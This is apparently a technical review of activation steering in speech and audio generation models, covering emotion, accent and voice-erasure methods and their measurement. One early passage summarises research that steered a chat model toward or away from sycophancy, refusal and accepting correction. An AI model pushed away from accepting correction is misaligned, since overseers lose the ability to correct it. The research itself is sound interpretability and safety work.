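# Activation steering of generative speech and audio models

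## What is activation steering, and how does a model generate sound?

Activation steering alters what a trained neural network produces without changing its input or learned weights. As the network runs, a few lines of extra code add a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its intermediate results. This can make a text model write more warmly or a speech model sound sadder. Researchers developed the method on text models, mostly from 2022 on, and since 2025 they have applied it to models that generate speech, music and other audio. Nearly all of the audio work consists of preprints, and nearly all of it uses open models because steering requires access to the network's internals, which commercial voice services do not provide.

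The models in this report are transformers or contain one. A transformer takes in a sequence of items (pieces of words, or slices of sound), turns each item into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. Each layer takes the current activation, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream, and a final step converts its last value into a prediction. In the main transformer of Moshi, a spoken dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

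Every layer adds to the sum in the residual stream, so outside code can add to it too. Whatever the code adds at layer 13 stays in the sum, and the later layers process it along with everything else.

### From examples to a vector

The usual recipe for the vector is difference in means, and it needs two sets of examples. Run the model on examples that have the attribute, say happy speech, record the activation at one layer each time, and take the average. Do the same with examples that lack the attribute, and subtract:

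v = mean(h with the attribute) − mean(h without it)

During generation the code then replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two happy recordings give (5, 5) and (7, 7), with mean (6, 6). Two neutral ones give (1, 2) and (5, 2), with mean (3, 2). The steering vector is (6, 6) − (3, 2) = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The model then generates a new, neutral sentence with activation (4, 3). Steering changes this to (7, 7) with α = 1 and to (5.5, 5) with α = 0.5. With α = −1 it becomes (1, −1), which is further from the happy mean.

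Averaging is meant to remove differences unrelated to mood, such as speaker, sentence and microphone. These tend to cancel if both sets of recordings are large and well matched. If all the happy clips come from one woman and all the neutral ones from one man, the difference between speakers doesn't cancel, and the vector will change the voice along with the mood.

The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of v. Many studies first scale v to length 1, which in the example gives (0.6, 0.8), and then α = 5 has the same effect as α = 1 did before. A strength of 2 therefore means little unless the reader knows the length of the vector and, ideally, of the activations. Several audio methods also renormalise, shrinking the steered activation back to the length it had before steering. In the example, (4, 3) has length 5 and (7, 7) has length 9.9, so the renormalised result is about (3.5,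 3.5). This turns the activation towards v without making it longer, though a very large α would still leave hardly any of the original direction.

Each example yields one activation per position, so researchers must also choose which activations to average. For text models, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares combinations of the common options: whether to record from the prompt, the answer or both, and whether to use the last position or the mean over all positions. Audio researchers face the same choice with many more positions per sentence.

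### Where the method came from

Arithmetic on internal vectors is older than large language models. By 2016, image researchers could add a smile to a generated face by moving along a "smile" direction, and similar arithmetic on word vectors had already worked for analogies. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for text generation that takes very little compute, called activation addition. The method runs the model on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result while the model processes a new prompt. Given the words "I hate you because", unsteered GPT-2 continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and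 I want to be with you forever". In another test, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings when a wedding vector was added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts also captures incidental differences, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (the 2024 conference version lists the first author as Rimsky). Each pair was a multiple-choice question that appeared twice, once with the answer letter for a behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, averaged the differences between the two versions, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. Because each question appears on both sides, this average equals the difference in means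 described above.

The behaviours came from AI safety research and included sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test (0.63 without it, 0.60 with it), although it changed some free-form answers. Panickssery and colleagues kept the multipliers small because GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger ones.

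That unevenness turned out to be typical. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviour datasets on which steering was already known to work well in some cases and badly in others. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences for individual examples pointed in roughly the same direction, and where the two groups of activations lay further apart along the vector. This is relevant to audio because difference in means always returns a vector, even when the examples share no direction.

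### Sound as tokens

Text comes in pieces that a model can predict one at a time, but sound is a wave. Measuring it 16,000 times a second produces 160,000 numbers in ten seconds, so a model that predicts them one by one can draw on only a very short stretch of sound. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, trained a small language model this way. Its context of 2,048 measurements covered 128 milliseconds, less than the length of a word, and its output was babble.

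The common solution is a neural audio codec, which uses one network to compress sound into discrete tokens and another to turn the tokens back into sound. The encoder first reduces each short slice of the wave to a list of numbers. A quantizer then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed table, the codebook, and keeps only the entry's index. One table small enough to be practical would be too coarse, so codecs use several in a row, a technique called residual vector quantization. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one approximates the error left by those before it. For example, if the first table holds multiples of 5 and the second holds whole numbers, the number 7.3 becomes 5, then 2, with 0.3 left over for a third table. Two codebooks of 1,024 entries each can express about a million combinations, as many as a single table with about a million entries.

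*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes Mimi, a codec that several other speech models have since adopted. Mimi splits sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second, and represents each frame with eight tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries. A second of audio therefore takes 100 tokens, while the text of a second of spoken English takes only three or four.

Kyutai trained the first of the eight codebooks to match the internal representations of a separate speech-understanding network, so its tokens, called semantic tokens, mostly encode what someone is saying. The other seven codebooks hold acoustic tokens, which supply the voice and fine sound detail. When Volhejn kept a recording's semantic tokens and had a model generate the rest again, the result had the same words in a completely different voice. This suggests, but does not prove, that speech will lose words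 when steering disrupts the choice of semantic tokens, and will keep its words but lose voice quality when steering disrupts only the acoustic tokens.

*SNAC* (2024) departs from this layout by running its codebooks at different frame rates, so one coarse token can span several fine ones.

### Where a vector can enter

An autoregressive model generates sound one step at a time and feeds each output back in as input. Generating several tokens per frame requires additional components. In Moshi, a large Temporal Transformer processes everything up to the current frame and condenses it into one context vector. A much smaller, six-layer Depth Transformer then generates that frame's tokens in sequence, each depending on the ones before it. Moshi also generates a running text of its own speech. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), the Temporal Transformer predicts the next text token, and the Depth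 Transformer then predicts the eight audio tokens. A third stream continuously carries the user's voice, which makes Moshi full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

Researchers can add a steering vector to the residual stream of the Temporal Transformer, where it can affect the words as well as the sound, or to the Depth Transformer, where it acts on the tokens of the current frame. They can also add it at the very end of the stack, as *EmoShift* (2026) does by adding emotion vectors to a speech model's output embeddings. *EmoShift* learns these vectors by training instead of computing them from averages. Wherever the vector enters an autoregressive model, the steered frame becomes part of the input for every later frame, so the effect continues after steering stops and a bad token can degrade later frames.

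Flow-matching and diffusion models work on a whole stretch of sound together. They usually start from random noise in the shape of a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch band has at each moment, or in the shape of some other compressed representation. At every refinement step a flow-matching network takes the current state x, the script and often a short reference recording, and predicts in which direction x should move:

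x(next) = x + (step size) × (predicted direction)

After a few dozen such steps, the noise has become a clean spectrogram, which another network converts into a wave. A diffusion model runs a similar loop, but its network is trained to estimate the noise in x so the loop can remove it.

Here the researcher has to choose a refinement step as well as a layer. F5-TTS, an open text-to-speech model of this type, has 22 layers and takes 32 steps, which gives 704 places for a push, each with activations for every frame. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested some of these places in *EmoSteer-TTS*. Steering only during the early steps had little effect on the emotion. Steering during the middle and late steps, when the spectrogram takes shape, had more effect, and steering at all steps gave the strongest emotion. Steering five layers spread through the model also worked better than steering any block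 of neighbouring layers. Their vector is a difference in means, filtered by frame position. They test the positions one by one with an emotion recogniser, keep the 200 that move the output most towards the wanted emotion, and combine these into one vector. They renormalise after each push.

Hybrid models combine the two designs. A speech language model generates a sequence of tokens, and a flow-matching stage turns them into detailed sound. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) builds a steering vector for each stage. For the language model, it uses the output of the attention component (the part of a layer that moves information between positions) at the last token of a finished utterance. For the flow-matching stage, it uses the residual stream at the frames most relevant to the emotion. It normalises the activation differences only for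 the flow-matching stage, so the same α gives a different steering strength in each stage.

### How researchers measure the result

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so most studies use other networks to score the generated audio. Several of these scores compare clips by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each clip. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

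| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | A speech recogniser transcribes the output. Wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the script | Voice, emotion and sound quality. A strong recogniser may return the right word for slurred speech |
| Speaker similarity | Cosine between voice embeddings of the output and of a reference recording | The words. A genuine change of emotion can also lower it |
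| Predicted naturalness | A network trained on listeners' ratings estimates the rating a clip would get | Kinds of damage that its training recordings did not contain |
| Emotion classifier | A network assigns a probability to each emotion | Whether anyone can understand the speech, and whether a listener would name the same emotion |
| Text–audio match | Cosine between the embeddings of a written description and of the audio, often from the model CLAP | Fine detail and much of the sound quality. Common for music and sound effects |

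WER can exceed 100%. If the script has ten words and the transcript gets eight of them wrong and adds five more, the WER is 130%. Complete silence scores exactly 100%, so it can score better than babble. Averages can also mislead. Nineteen perfect clips and one at 400% have a mean WER of 20%, and so do twenty clips that each lose one word in five, though a listener would judge the two sets very differently.

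Automatic quality scores are also not fully reliable. When Défossez and colleagues dropped one part of their codec's training objective, the automatic scores fell sharply while listeners rated the sound much higher. Human ratings are noisy. On a naturalness scale from 1 to 5, Xie and colleagues report 3.65 for one of their steered models and 3.81 for the best competing system, with spreads of around one point.

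Evaluating steered speech with an emotion classifier risks circularity if the same classifier helped build the steering vector. Xie and colleagues use the recogniser emotion2vec to pick the frames for their vector, so a good emotion2vec score afterwards could mean only that they had found what emotion2vec responds to. They therefore added a second model, SenseVoice. For F5-TTS, similarity to real emotional speech rose from 0.07 to 0.29 using emotion2vec's embeddings and from 0.04 to 0.26 using SenseVoice's. Because both measures rose, the gain is unlikely to be an artefact of one network, although both networks could have the same flaw.

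A raw emotion probability is also hard to interpret without knowing how high it could go. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion vectors in Moshi, scores real recordings of each emotion with the same classifier and reports its results as a percentage of the real recordings' score. If real surprised speech scores only 0.5 for surprise, then steered speech that scores 0.4 is fairly good, at 80%.

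All of these scores can change simply because any large enough push disturbs a network, and a classifier may happen to label the disturbed speech as angry. The random-vector control tests for this by repeating the intervention with a random vector of the same length, at the same layers and with the same timing. In the two-number example, the vector (4, −3) would work, since its length is also 5, and it moves (4, 3) to (8, 0). A random direction could easily be close to the real steering vector when there are only two numbers, but this almost never happens with 4,096, where the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.016. The control therefore applies a push of the same size that carries almost none of the attribute.

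*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* tested four random directions on 240 sentences each, with Moshi's text stream fixed to a script. The random pushes barely changed the distribution of emotions. The emotion vectors differed clearly from them in both emotion probability and WER, which reached 71.5% for surprise. This suggests that the damage to the words at that push size also depended on direction, though four random directions are limited evidence.

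This control is fairly easy to pass. A random direction mostly has little overlap with the directions the model uses, so beating it shows only that the steering vector changes something that affects the output. That might be loudness or speaking rate, which is only incidentally related to anger. Harder comparisons use a vector of the same length for a different emotion, or a vector computed from the same recordings with shuffled labels.

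## Does the method carry over from text models to text-to-speech?

The method mostly carries over. Adding an average difference to the activations, as in text models, changes the emotion or accent of synthetic speech and usually leaves the words intelligible. The new difficulty is changing one feature of the voice without changing others. Current text-to-speech models read a script in the voice of a person heard in a short reference recording. Researchers call this zero-shot synthesis because the model needs no extra training for a new speaker. The recording sets the emotion, the accent and the timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognisable at any pitch) together, and a vector meant for one of these can easily carry part of another.

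Most of the evidence comes from three studies. EmoSteer-TTS, which Xie and colleagues published in August 2025, steers flow-matching models. Yang and Hansen's *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) steers an autoregressive model. *EmoShift* learns its vectors by training. According to the reference list of *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026), the accent study appeared at an IEEE workshop and *EmoShift* at the ICASSP conference.

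### Emotion in flow-matching models

Xie and colleagues steered three open models. F5-TTS and E2-TTS are pure flow-matching models. CosyVoice2 is a hybrid, and they steered only its flow-matching stage. To build the steering vectors, they collected 6,900 English and Chinese clips from eleven existing datasets, covering neutral speech and six emotions: anger, happiness, sadness, disgust, surprise and fear.

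1. Generate random sentences with neutral clips as reference recordings, then with emotional ones. The two groups of clips do not have to match in speaker or wording.
2. Record the activations at every fifth layer (every third in the smaller E2-TTS). Because the utterances differ in length, stretch or shrink each sequence to the average length.
3. Average each group position by position, subtract, and scale the difference to length 1.
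4. Find the 200 most effective positions with emotion2vec, by adding the difference from each position in turn to every frame of a new neutral utterance. Combine these 200 into one vector, with more weight on the higher scores.

The weights in step 4 have little effect. They come from a softmax over probabilities, so the largest can be at most 2.7 times the smallest, and the result is close to a plain average. It is less clear what makes a position good. After the stretching in step 2, position 100 of 300 is a third of the way through every sentence, but it falls on a different sound in each one. The search may therefore filter out noise more than it finds emotional moments.

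During generation, the code printed with the paper adds the vector only to the frames of the reference recording. The new speech changes because the network processes it together with the recording. The code scales the vector to length 1 over all the recording's frames combined, so at a given α, the vector changes each frame less when the recording is longer. With this scaling, α = 2 converts neutral speech to the target emotion, and values between 0 and 2 give milder versions. Listeners gave F5-TTS 4.00 out of 5 for how smoothly the emotion increased, compared with 3.50 for the best competing system, with spreads of about one point.

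Removing an emotion takes a different formula, because the reference may contain a lot of it or very little. The method first measures how much of the activation h lies along the emotion vector ŝ (scaled to length 1), then subtracts a multiple β of that amount:

h′ = h − β(ŝ · h)ŝ

In the earlier example with two numbers, ŝ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (4, 3), so h contains 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 units of the emotion. Setting β = 1 gives (1.12, −0.84), which contains none. Xie and colleagues use β = 2.5, which gives (−3.2, −6.6). This contains −7.2 units, so their "erasure" goes well past neutral into the opposite direction before it renormalises. It still seems to work, since listeners rated the removal at 4.02 out of 5 for F5-TTS, against 1.21 for the unsteered model.

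The two operations can also be used together. Removing fear and adding happiness lowered emotion2vec's probability for fear by 0.33 and raised its probability for happiness by 0.28.

At α = 2, steering slightly reduced word accuracy and speaker similarity. Across 100 neutral reference clips, F5-TTS's WER rose from 2.14% to 2.79% and its speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64. E2-TTS's WER rose from 2.71% to 3.28% and its speaker similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Results were about the same on datasets that weren't used to build the vectors. At α = 3, the speech could become unintelligible.

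The comparison with other systems needs more caution, because Xie and colleagues scored most competitors on demo clips published by their developers, which use different sentences and voices. In an appendix, they ran the open systems on identical material, but warned that they could not guarantee the quality of their reproductions. In that test, CosyVoice2 with a written instruction naming the emotion reached an average emotion similarity of 0.24, a WER of 2.71% and a speaker similarity of 0.69. With steering, it reached 0.275, 2.83% and 0.65. Steering thus conveyed slightly more emotion than the instruction but matched the speaker's voice slightly less closely. Its clearer advantage is continuous control of intensity, which a written instruction does not offer.

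Pitch rose with steering for anger, happiness and surprise, and fell for sadness, much as it does in people. It showed no consistent trend for fear or disgust. The experiment had no random-vector control, so support for the emotion scores comes from the comparison with unsteered speech and from the second recogniser.

### The two stages of a hybrid model

In a hybrid such as CosyVoice2, researchers can steer the language model instead of the flow-matching stage. In *CoCoEmo* (ICML 2026), Wang, Tan and colleagues tested which stage produces the emotion by giving one stage an emotional reference recording and the other a neutral one. When only the flow-matching stage received the emotional recording, the loudness curves for different emotions stayed similar, with an agreement of 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. When only the language model received it, agreement fell to 0.31, and the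 pitch curves also differed more. The language model evidently determines most of the melody and emphasis.

They then steered that stage with a difference in means that follows the text method more closely than EmoSteer-TTS does. They paired each emotional clip with a neutral one from the same speaker, using the same sentence where the data allowed it. To choose the layers, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the emotion from frozen activations. The probes were most accurate in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Across layers, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.51, so probe accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to which layers to steer.

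On recordings that human raters had heard as expressing mixed emotions, steering at layers 14 and 17 with α = 5 raised the average probability of the target emotions from 0.065 to 0.149. Speaker similarity stayed at 0.87, and WER did not get worse. The experiment is one of the few in text-to-speech to include a random vector of the same size as a control, and that vector moved the speech towards the target emotions less than the emotion vectors did. A written instruction raised the probability more, to 0.200, but the resulting speech matched the proportions of the mixture less closely.

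Steering did better when the words contradicted the target emotion. On the sentences with the largest mismatch, steering at α = 6 raised the probability of the target emotion from 0.197 to 0.504, compared with 0.436 for an instruction. Only 10 to 13 people rated naturalness, and they gave the steered speech 4.40, compared with 4.22 without steering. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping α below 4.5 because larger values occasionally made words harder to understand. Their α multiplies the unscaled difference between the means, so it cannot be compared with the α of 2 in EmoSteer-TTS.

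*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* compares steering the flow-matching stage of CosyVoice2 with steering its language model, using the same clips. At each stage's stronger setting, the emotional gains were nearly equal, with a target-emotion probability of 0.160 for flow-matching steering and 0.149 for language-model steering. Flow-matching steering reduced speaker similarity from 0.871 to 0.807, while language-model steering left it at 0.870. Steering both stages raised the target-emotion probability only slightly, to 0.163, and still reduced speaker similarity.

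Probe results suggest that this is because the flow-matching stage represents how a particular speaker sounds when angry more than it represents anger in general. In that stage, a probe identified emotion with 89% accuracy for speakers it had trained on, but only 62% for new speakers. In the language model, the figures were 80% and 71%. The flow-matching stage also receives a description of the speaker's voice as a direct input, while the language model does not. A researcher with a pure flow-matching model can't steer a language model instead, although the small loss in F5-TTS shows that the damage from steering flow matching can be mild.

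### Accent in an autoregressive model

A zero-shot model given a recording of a Mandarin speaker's English reproduces the accent along with the voice. Yang and Hansen wanted to keep the voice but make the accent American. They steered only the main transformer of Qwen3-TTS, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. This transformer has 28 layers and predicts one semantic token per 80-millisecond frame. A small second transformer adds 15 acoustic tokens for each frame.

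Their examples come from two matched collections in which four native speakers of American English and four Mandarin speakers read the same sentences. For each script, they picked another sentence and used all eight readings of it as reference recordings. The model therefore spoke each script eight times, from references that differed only in speaker. They recorded each layer's output, averaged it over all generated frames, and subtracted the native mean from the accented mean.

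The two groups still differ in timbre as well as accent. To keep timbre out of the vector, Yang and Hansen randomly changed the pitch, resonances and tonal balance of about 70% of the reference recordings. These changes make the speaker sound like someone else but hardly affect the pronunciation.

During generation, they subtract the vector, multiplied by α, from every new frame at one layer and then renormalise. They do not scale the vector to length 1, so α = 1 removes exactly the average gap between accented and native speech, and α = 2 overshoots the native mean by the same distance.

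The table gives their results at α = 1 on held-out sentences by the same speakers. A classifier labels each clip as one of seven accents, and predicted naturalness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Reference accent | Layer steered | Labelled American | Labelled Mandarin-accented | Speaker similarity | Predicted naturalness | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | American | none | 100% | 0% | 0.87 | 3.34 | 1.04% |
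| 0.6B | Mandarin | none | 0% | 82.1% | 0.85 | 3.31 | 3.98% |
| 0.6B | Mandarin | 15 | 97.3% | 1.8% | 0.73 | 3.18 | 2.64% |
| 1.7B | American | none | 100% | 0% | 0.87 | 3.38 | 0.97% |
| 1.7B | Mandarin | none | 1.1% | 83.9% | 0.84 | 3.33 | 3.40% |
| 1.7B | Mandarin | 10 | 79.9% | 18.1% | 0.76 | 3.22 | 2.63% |
| 1.7B | Mandarin | 15 | 88.7% | 9.5% | 0.76 | 3.32 | 2.24% |

In the larger model, steering layer 15 nearly replaced one accent with the other without reducing predicted naturalness. Unusually for steering, the word error rate (WER) also fell, probably because speech recognisers make more errors on accented speech. The same model had a WER of 0.97% with an American reference, so steering closed about half of the gap between that and the unsteered WER. This improvement could mask any small damage to the words.

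Yang and Hansen tried seven layers and found that the middle ones gave the best balance. Steering early or late layers changed the accent less and kept more of the voice, but could make the speech less natural and less intelligible. Yang and Hansen explain this only by analogy with text models, where earlier work on personality traits had also found the middle layers most effective. The emotion probes in CosyVoice2 peaked in a similar region. This is some of the more direct evidence that findings about text models carry over to speech, but seven layers are a coarse sample, and the layers were compared on sentences by the same four accented speakers who supplied the vector.

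### Did the voice survive?

Speaker similarity in the 1.7B model fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The steered voice may sound like a different person, or the embeddings used to compute the score may partly encode accent, so that the intended change lowers it. To separate the two, Yang and Hansen averaged the voice embeddings for each of seven accents and removed from every embedding the directions along which these averages differ. Similarity then fell by 0.06 instead of 0.08, and by 0.13 instead of 0.18 with a second embedding network. By this estimate, about a quarter of the drop reflected accent and the rest a real change in the voice.

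A cruder test is whether the similarity exceeds the threshold a security system would use for "same person". Before the correction, 84% of the steered clips passed with the first network and 88% with the second. After the correction, 99% and 95% passed. The smaller model lost more of the voice, and only 88% of its clips passed with the second network even after the correction. The correction may slightly overstate how well the voice is preserved, because each accent average comes from just four speakers and the removed directions could contain some of their timbre as well as their accent.

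Thirteen listeners compared 20 sets of clips. They heard a clear shift towards an American accent and rated the timbre match somewhat lower after steering, but still above 4.1 out of 5.

The size and preparation of the example set affected the voice more than the accent. A vector from 40 clips, without the random voice changes, gave 95.6% American labels and a speaker similarity of 0.70. With 4,000 clips and the voice changes, the figures were 88.7% and 0.76. Forty unaltered clips were therefore enough to shift the accent, and the extra data and voice changes mainly helped to keep the speaker's identity out of the vector.

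Yang and Hansen also tested steering on speakers who weren't used to build the vector, using 100 recordings from a collection of Mandarin speakers with widely varying English. Cloning worked badly even without steering, with a WER of 56.4%. Steering at layer 15 lowered the WER to 32.4% and raised the share of clips labelled American from 0% to 48.9%. Two details weaken this result. The classifier labelled only 3% of the unsteered clips as Mandarin-accented, so it probably fits these speakers poorly. Eight of the 100 attempts also failed with steering, compared with three without it, and the 48.9% matches a count over successful clips only (45 of 92). The share of all 100 attempts would be 45%.

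An attempt fails when the model never produces its stop token and keeps generating. At α = 2, this happened often when the vector was added at an early layer, particularly in the smaller model. Overall, the accent changed somewhat more at that strength, but the speaker sounded like a noticeably different person.

Like EmoSteer-TTS, this experiment has no random-vector control to test whether other vectors would also change the accent. Any push that weakens the influence of the reference recording might let the model return to its default accent, which may well be American, and would also lower speaker similarity. The high timbre ratings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

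### Vectors learned by training

*EmoShift* is activation steering in a looser sense. For each emotion e it trains a square matrix W of about two million numbers, and computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + αε(hW)

The constant ε is 0.001, and α is 1 during training. The shift depends on each frame's activations, so there is no fixed vector like the one a difference in means produces. The base model is CosyVoice-300M-Instruct, an earlier model related to CosyVoice2. It stays frozen while training adjusts the matrices to make real emotional recordings more probable. The training data are 300 English sentences, each read by ten speakers in five styles (neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised).

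The base model already receives the name of the emotion as a text prompt, so the comparison shows what the matrices add to prompting. At α = 1, a recogniser identified the intended emotion in 74.3% of clips, up from 69.7%. Fine-tuning the entire model on the same data changed 311 million parameters instead of 10 million but left the rate at 69.7%. WER rose only from 7.4% to 7.9%.

In a sweep from α = 1 to α = 4 in steps of 0.5, emotion recognition improved steadily from α = 1.5 to a peak of 75.9% at α = 3, then dropped sharply at α = 4 to below the level of the base model. Even at the peak, the gain does not justify the extra word errors. Between α = 1 and α = 3, recognition rose by less than two percentage points while WER rose from 7.9% to 11.6%. Sadness and surprise improved by seven to eight points, but happiness fell back to the same score it had without steering.

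Ten listeners heard neighbouring versions from this range, such as α = 1.5 and α = 2, and chose the one with the stronger emotion.

| Emotion | Higher α judged stronger |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 68.4% |
| Anger | 64.5% |
| Sadness | 61.2% |
| Neutral | 55.8% |
| Happiness | 48.6% |

Each percentage is based on about 200 judgements, with five sentences per emotion and four pairs per sentence. Guessing would often give anything between 43% and 57%, so only surprise, anger and sadness clearly became stronger. A stronger neutral is also hard to define.

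This evidence is indirect for contrastive vectors. The results show that a small linear change at the very end of the language model can add emotion, and that adjusting its strength controls the emotion only up to a point. They don't show that averaging activations would find the same change, because training used real emotional speech as the target and had far more freedom than a single direction allows. *EmoShift* doesn't include a comparison with a difference in means, which would answer the question.

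### Removing a voice and correcting a word

A vector can also target a speaker's identity deliberately. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) proposes TruS, a method for people who do not want a speech model to imitate them. It runs on F5-TTS and needs one recording of the person. The method averages the activations for 30 other speakers, subtracts this average from the activations for the protected speaker, and scales the difference to length 1. It then applies the same projection formula as EmoSteer-TTS, with a strength of 1.2, mainly at the layers and refinement steps where the protected speaker differs most from the average.

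For ten speakers who were not in the training data, similarity to the real voice fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and WER rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. On a separate set of emotional recordings, emotion similarity barely changed (0.732 to 0.723), so the method preserved at least some of the reference's other characteristics.

At a similarity of 0.488, though, the likeness is weakened but perhaps still recognisable. An earlier method that retrains the model reduced similarity for speakers from the training data to 0.106, compared with 0.477 for TruS. But retraining also reduced similarity for everyone else, from 0.678 to 0.290, whereas TruS leaves other speakers alone because it runs only when a protected voice comes in. Using more comparison speakers did not consistently lower similarity, which was 0.535 with 10, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50 for speakers from the training data. Each test had only ten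 protected speakers, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

Controlling pronunciation requires finer edits than a vector applied to the whole utterance can provide. Lee, Stitsyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Activation Editing for Post-hoc Prosody and Mispronunciation Correction in TTS Models*, compute a separate edit for each letter or speech sound. They train a probe to predict a property such as pitch from an activation, then change the activation in small steps that raise the prediction until it reaches the target value. Without constraints, this process can produce activations that the model would never generate itself, which result in noise. To prevent this, they edit a compressed, 16-number version of the activation, which can represent little except realistic values.

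The method was tested on Tacotron 2, an older single-voice model with 28 million parameters. Given a spoken example of the right pronunciation, it corrected difficult words in 78 test sentences and cut the word error rate from 15.1% to 5.6%. Twenty listeners preferred the corrected versions. The method could also change pitch, duration and loudness, and an edit could target one word. These controls were not fully independent, since lengthening a sound slightly changed its pitch. The results show that even a small speech model's activations contain separate, usable information about pitch and pronunciation, but they don't show that a fixed vector would work.

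### What moves reliably, and at what cost

Accent changed most completely, with the share of speech labeled American rising from almost none to nearly nine in ten or more. That evidence covers one accent, one direction of change and one family of models. The evidence for emotion is broader, with gains in several models of two different types, but the gains are smaller and depend on the emotion. In *EmoShift*, steering works more reliably for surprise, anger and sadness than for happiness, and in Moshi a vector for one emotion sometimes produces another. Steering can weaken speaker identity but has not fully removed it on its own.

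Steering at moderate strength usually loses some of the original voice but leaves the words mostly intact. The loss is smallest when emotion is steered in the language model, using examples that match in speaker and sentence. In three cases, problems start at no more than twice the best strength, though the units differ. EmoSteer-TTS works at α = 2 and can fail at 3, the accent vector works at 1 and changes the speaker at 2, and *EmoShift* works best at 3 and collapses by 4. Some attributes may have no usable range, as a failed attempt to steer voice-acting styles suggests.

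## Does a vector computed from text work on speech?

The emotion and accent vectors described so far all came from speech. They show that steering works on speech models, but not that a vector computed from written sentences can change how a model sounds. Such transfer would be useful because matched written examples are cheaper and easier to produce than matched recordings. It is also plausible, because many speech models are text models with further training on audio, and both kinds of input pass through the same layers.

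To show full transfer, a study must compute a vector from text alone and measure a change in the sound the model generates. Each existing study does only one of these.

### Text vectors in models that answer in writing

Audio-language models accept speech and text, and most answer in text. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how four such models reason about spoken questions. Their method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They gave each model 100 written competition maths problems, once with a short cue to reason and once without it, recorded the activation at the last prompt position, and averaged the differences. During generation, they added this vector to the last three to five layers and renormalised.

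On spoken test questions, the text vector raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 0.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 2.1 in Voxtral, 2.5 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 4.4 in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with chain-of-thought prompting alone. The average gain was 2.5 points with the text vector and 1.4 with a vector computed from synthesised recordings of the same maths problems. In Voxtral, a vector computed from about ten written problems worked nearly as well as one computed from all 100.

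These gains are modest, and the experiment has no random-vector control. Audio Flamingo 3 had the largest gain, but it was uneven, with the score rising from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary maths and falling from 27.4% to 20.0% on college maths. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model gave an average of 35.3%, almost as high as the 35.9% with the text vector.

The transfer is also narrow, because the text and speech vectors both measure the effect of a written cue at the end of the prompt. They differ only in whether the question before the cue is written or spoken. Ieong and colleagues also used spoken questions to choose the layers and steering strength, so the method still needed some speech.

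In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) use contrastive activation addition, the method from the Llama 2 experiments, to make a general model specialise in one task. To compute a transcription vector, they pair 300 speech clips with written instructions to transcribe them, then pair the same clips with written instructions for other tasks, such as summarising or translating. They record the activation at the last position of each instruction and subtract the mean for the other tasks from the mean for transcription. Anything specific to the clips should cancel because both sets use the same ones.

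With no instruction, the transcription vector reduced Qwen2-Audio's WER on English audiobook clips from 239.9% to 8.35%, while a random vector of the same length only reduced it to 196.7%. A written instruction alone reduced it to 4.18%, and the instruction and the vector together reduced it to 3.75%. A similar vector for emotion recognition, combined with an instruction, raised the model's accuracy from 70.0% to 74.2%.

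The transcription vector doesn't come from text alone, since an audio clip precedes every instruction. But it also works at audio positions, even though Baroudi and colleagues recorded it at text positions. Adding it only at text positions gave a word error rate of 14.90%, and adding it at audio positions too lowered the rate to 8.35%. Adding the vector there evidently left the content of the audio mostly intact.

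A second vector in the same study comes from text alone. Both models often transcribed Arabic, Hindi or Russian speech in Latin letters, even when the instruction named the correct script. To correct this, Baroudi and colleagues computed the vector from 30 English sentences that the model translated into the target language. They measured its effect with the character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters instead of words.

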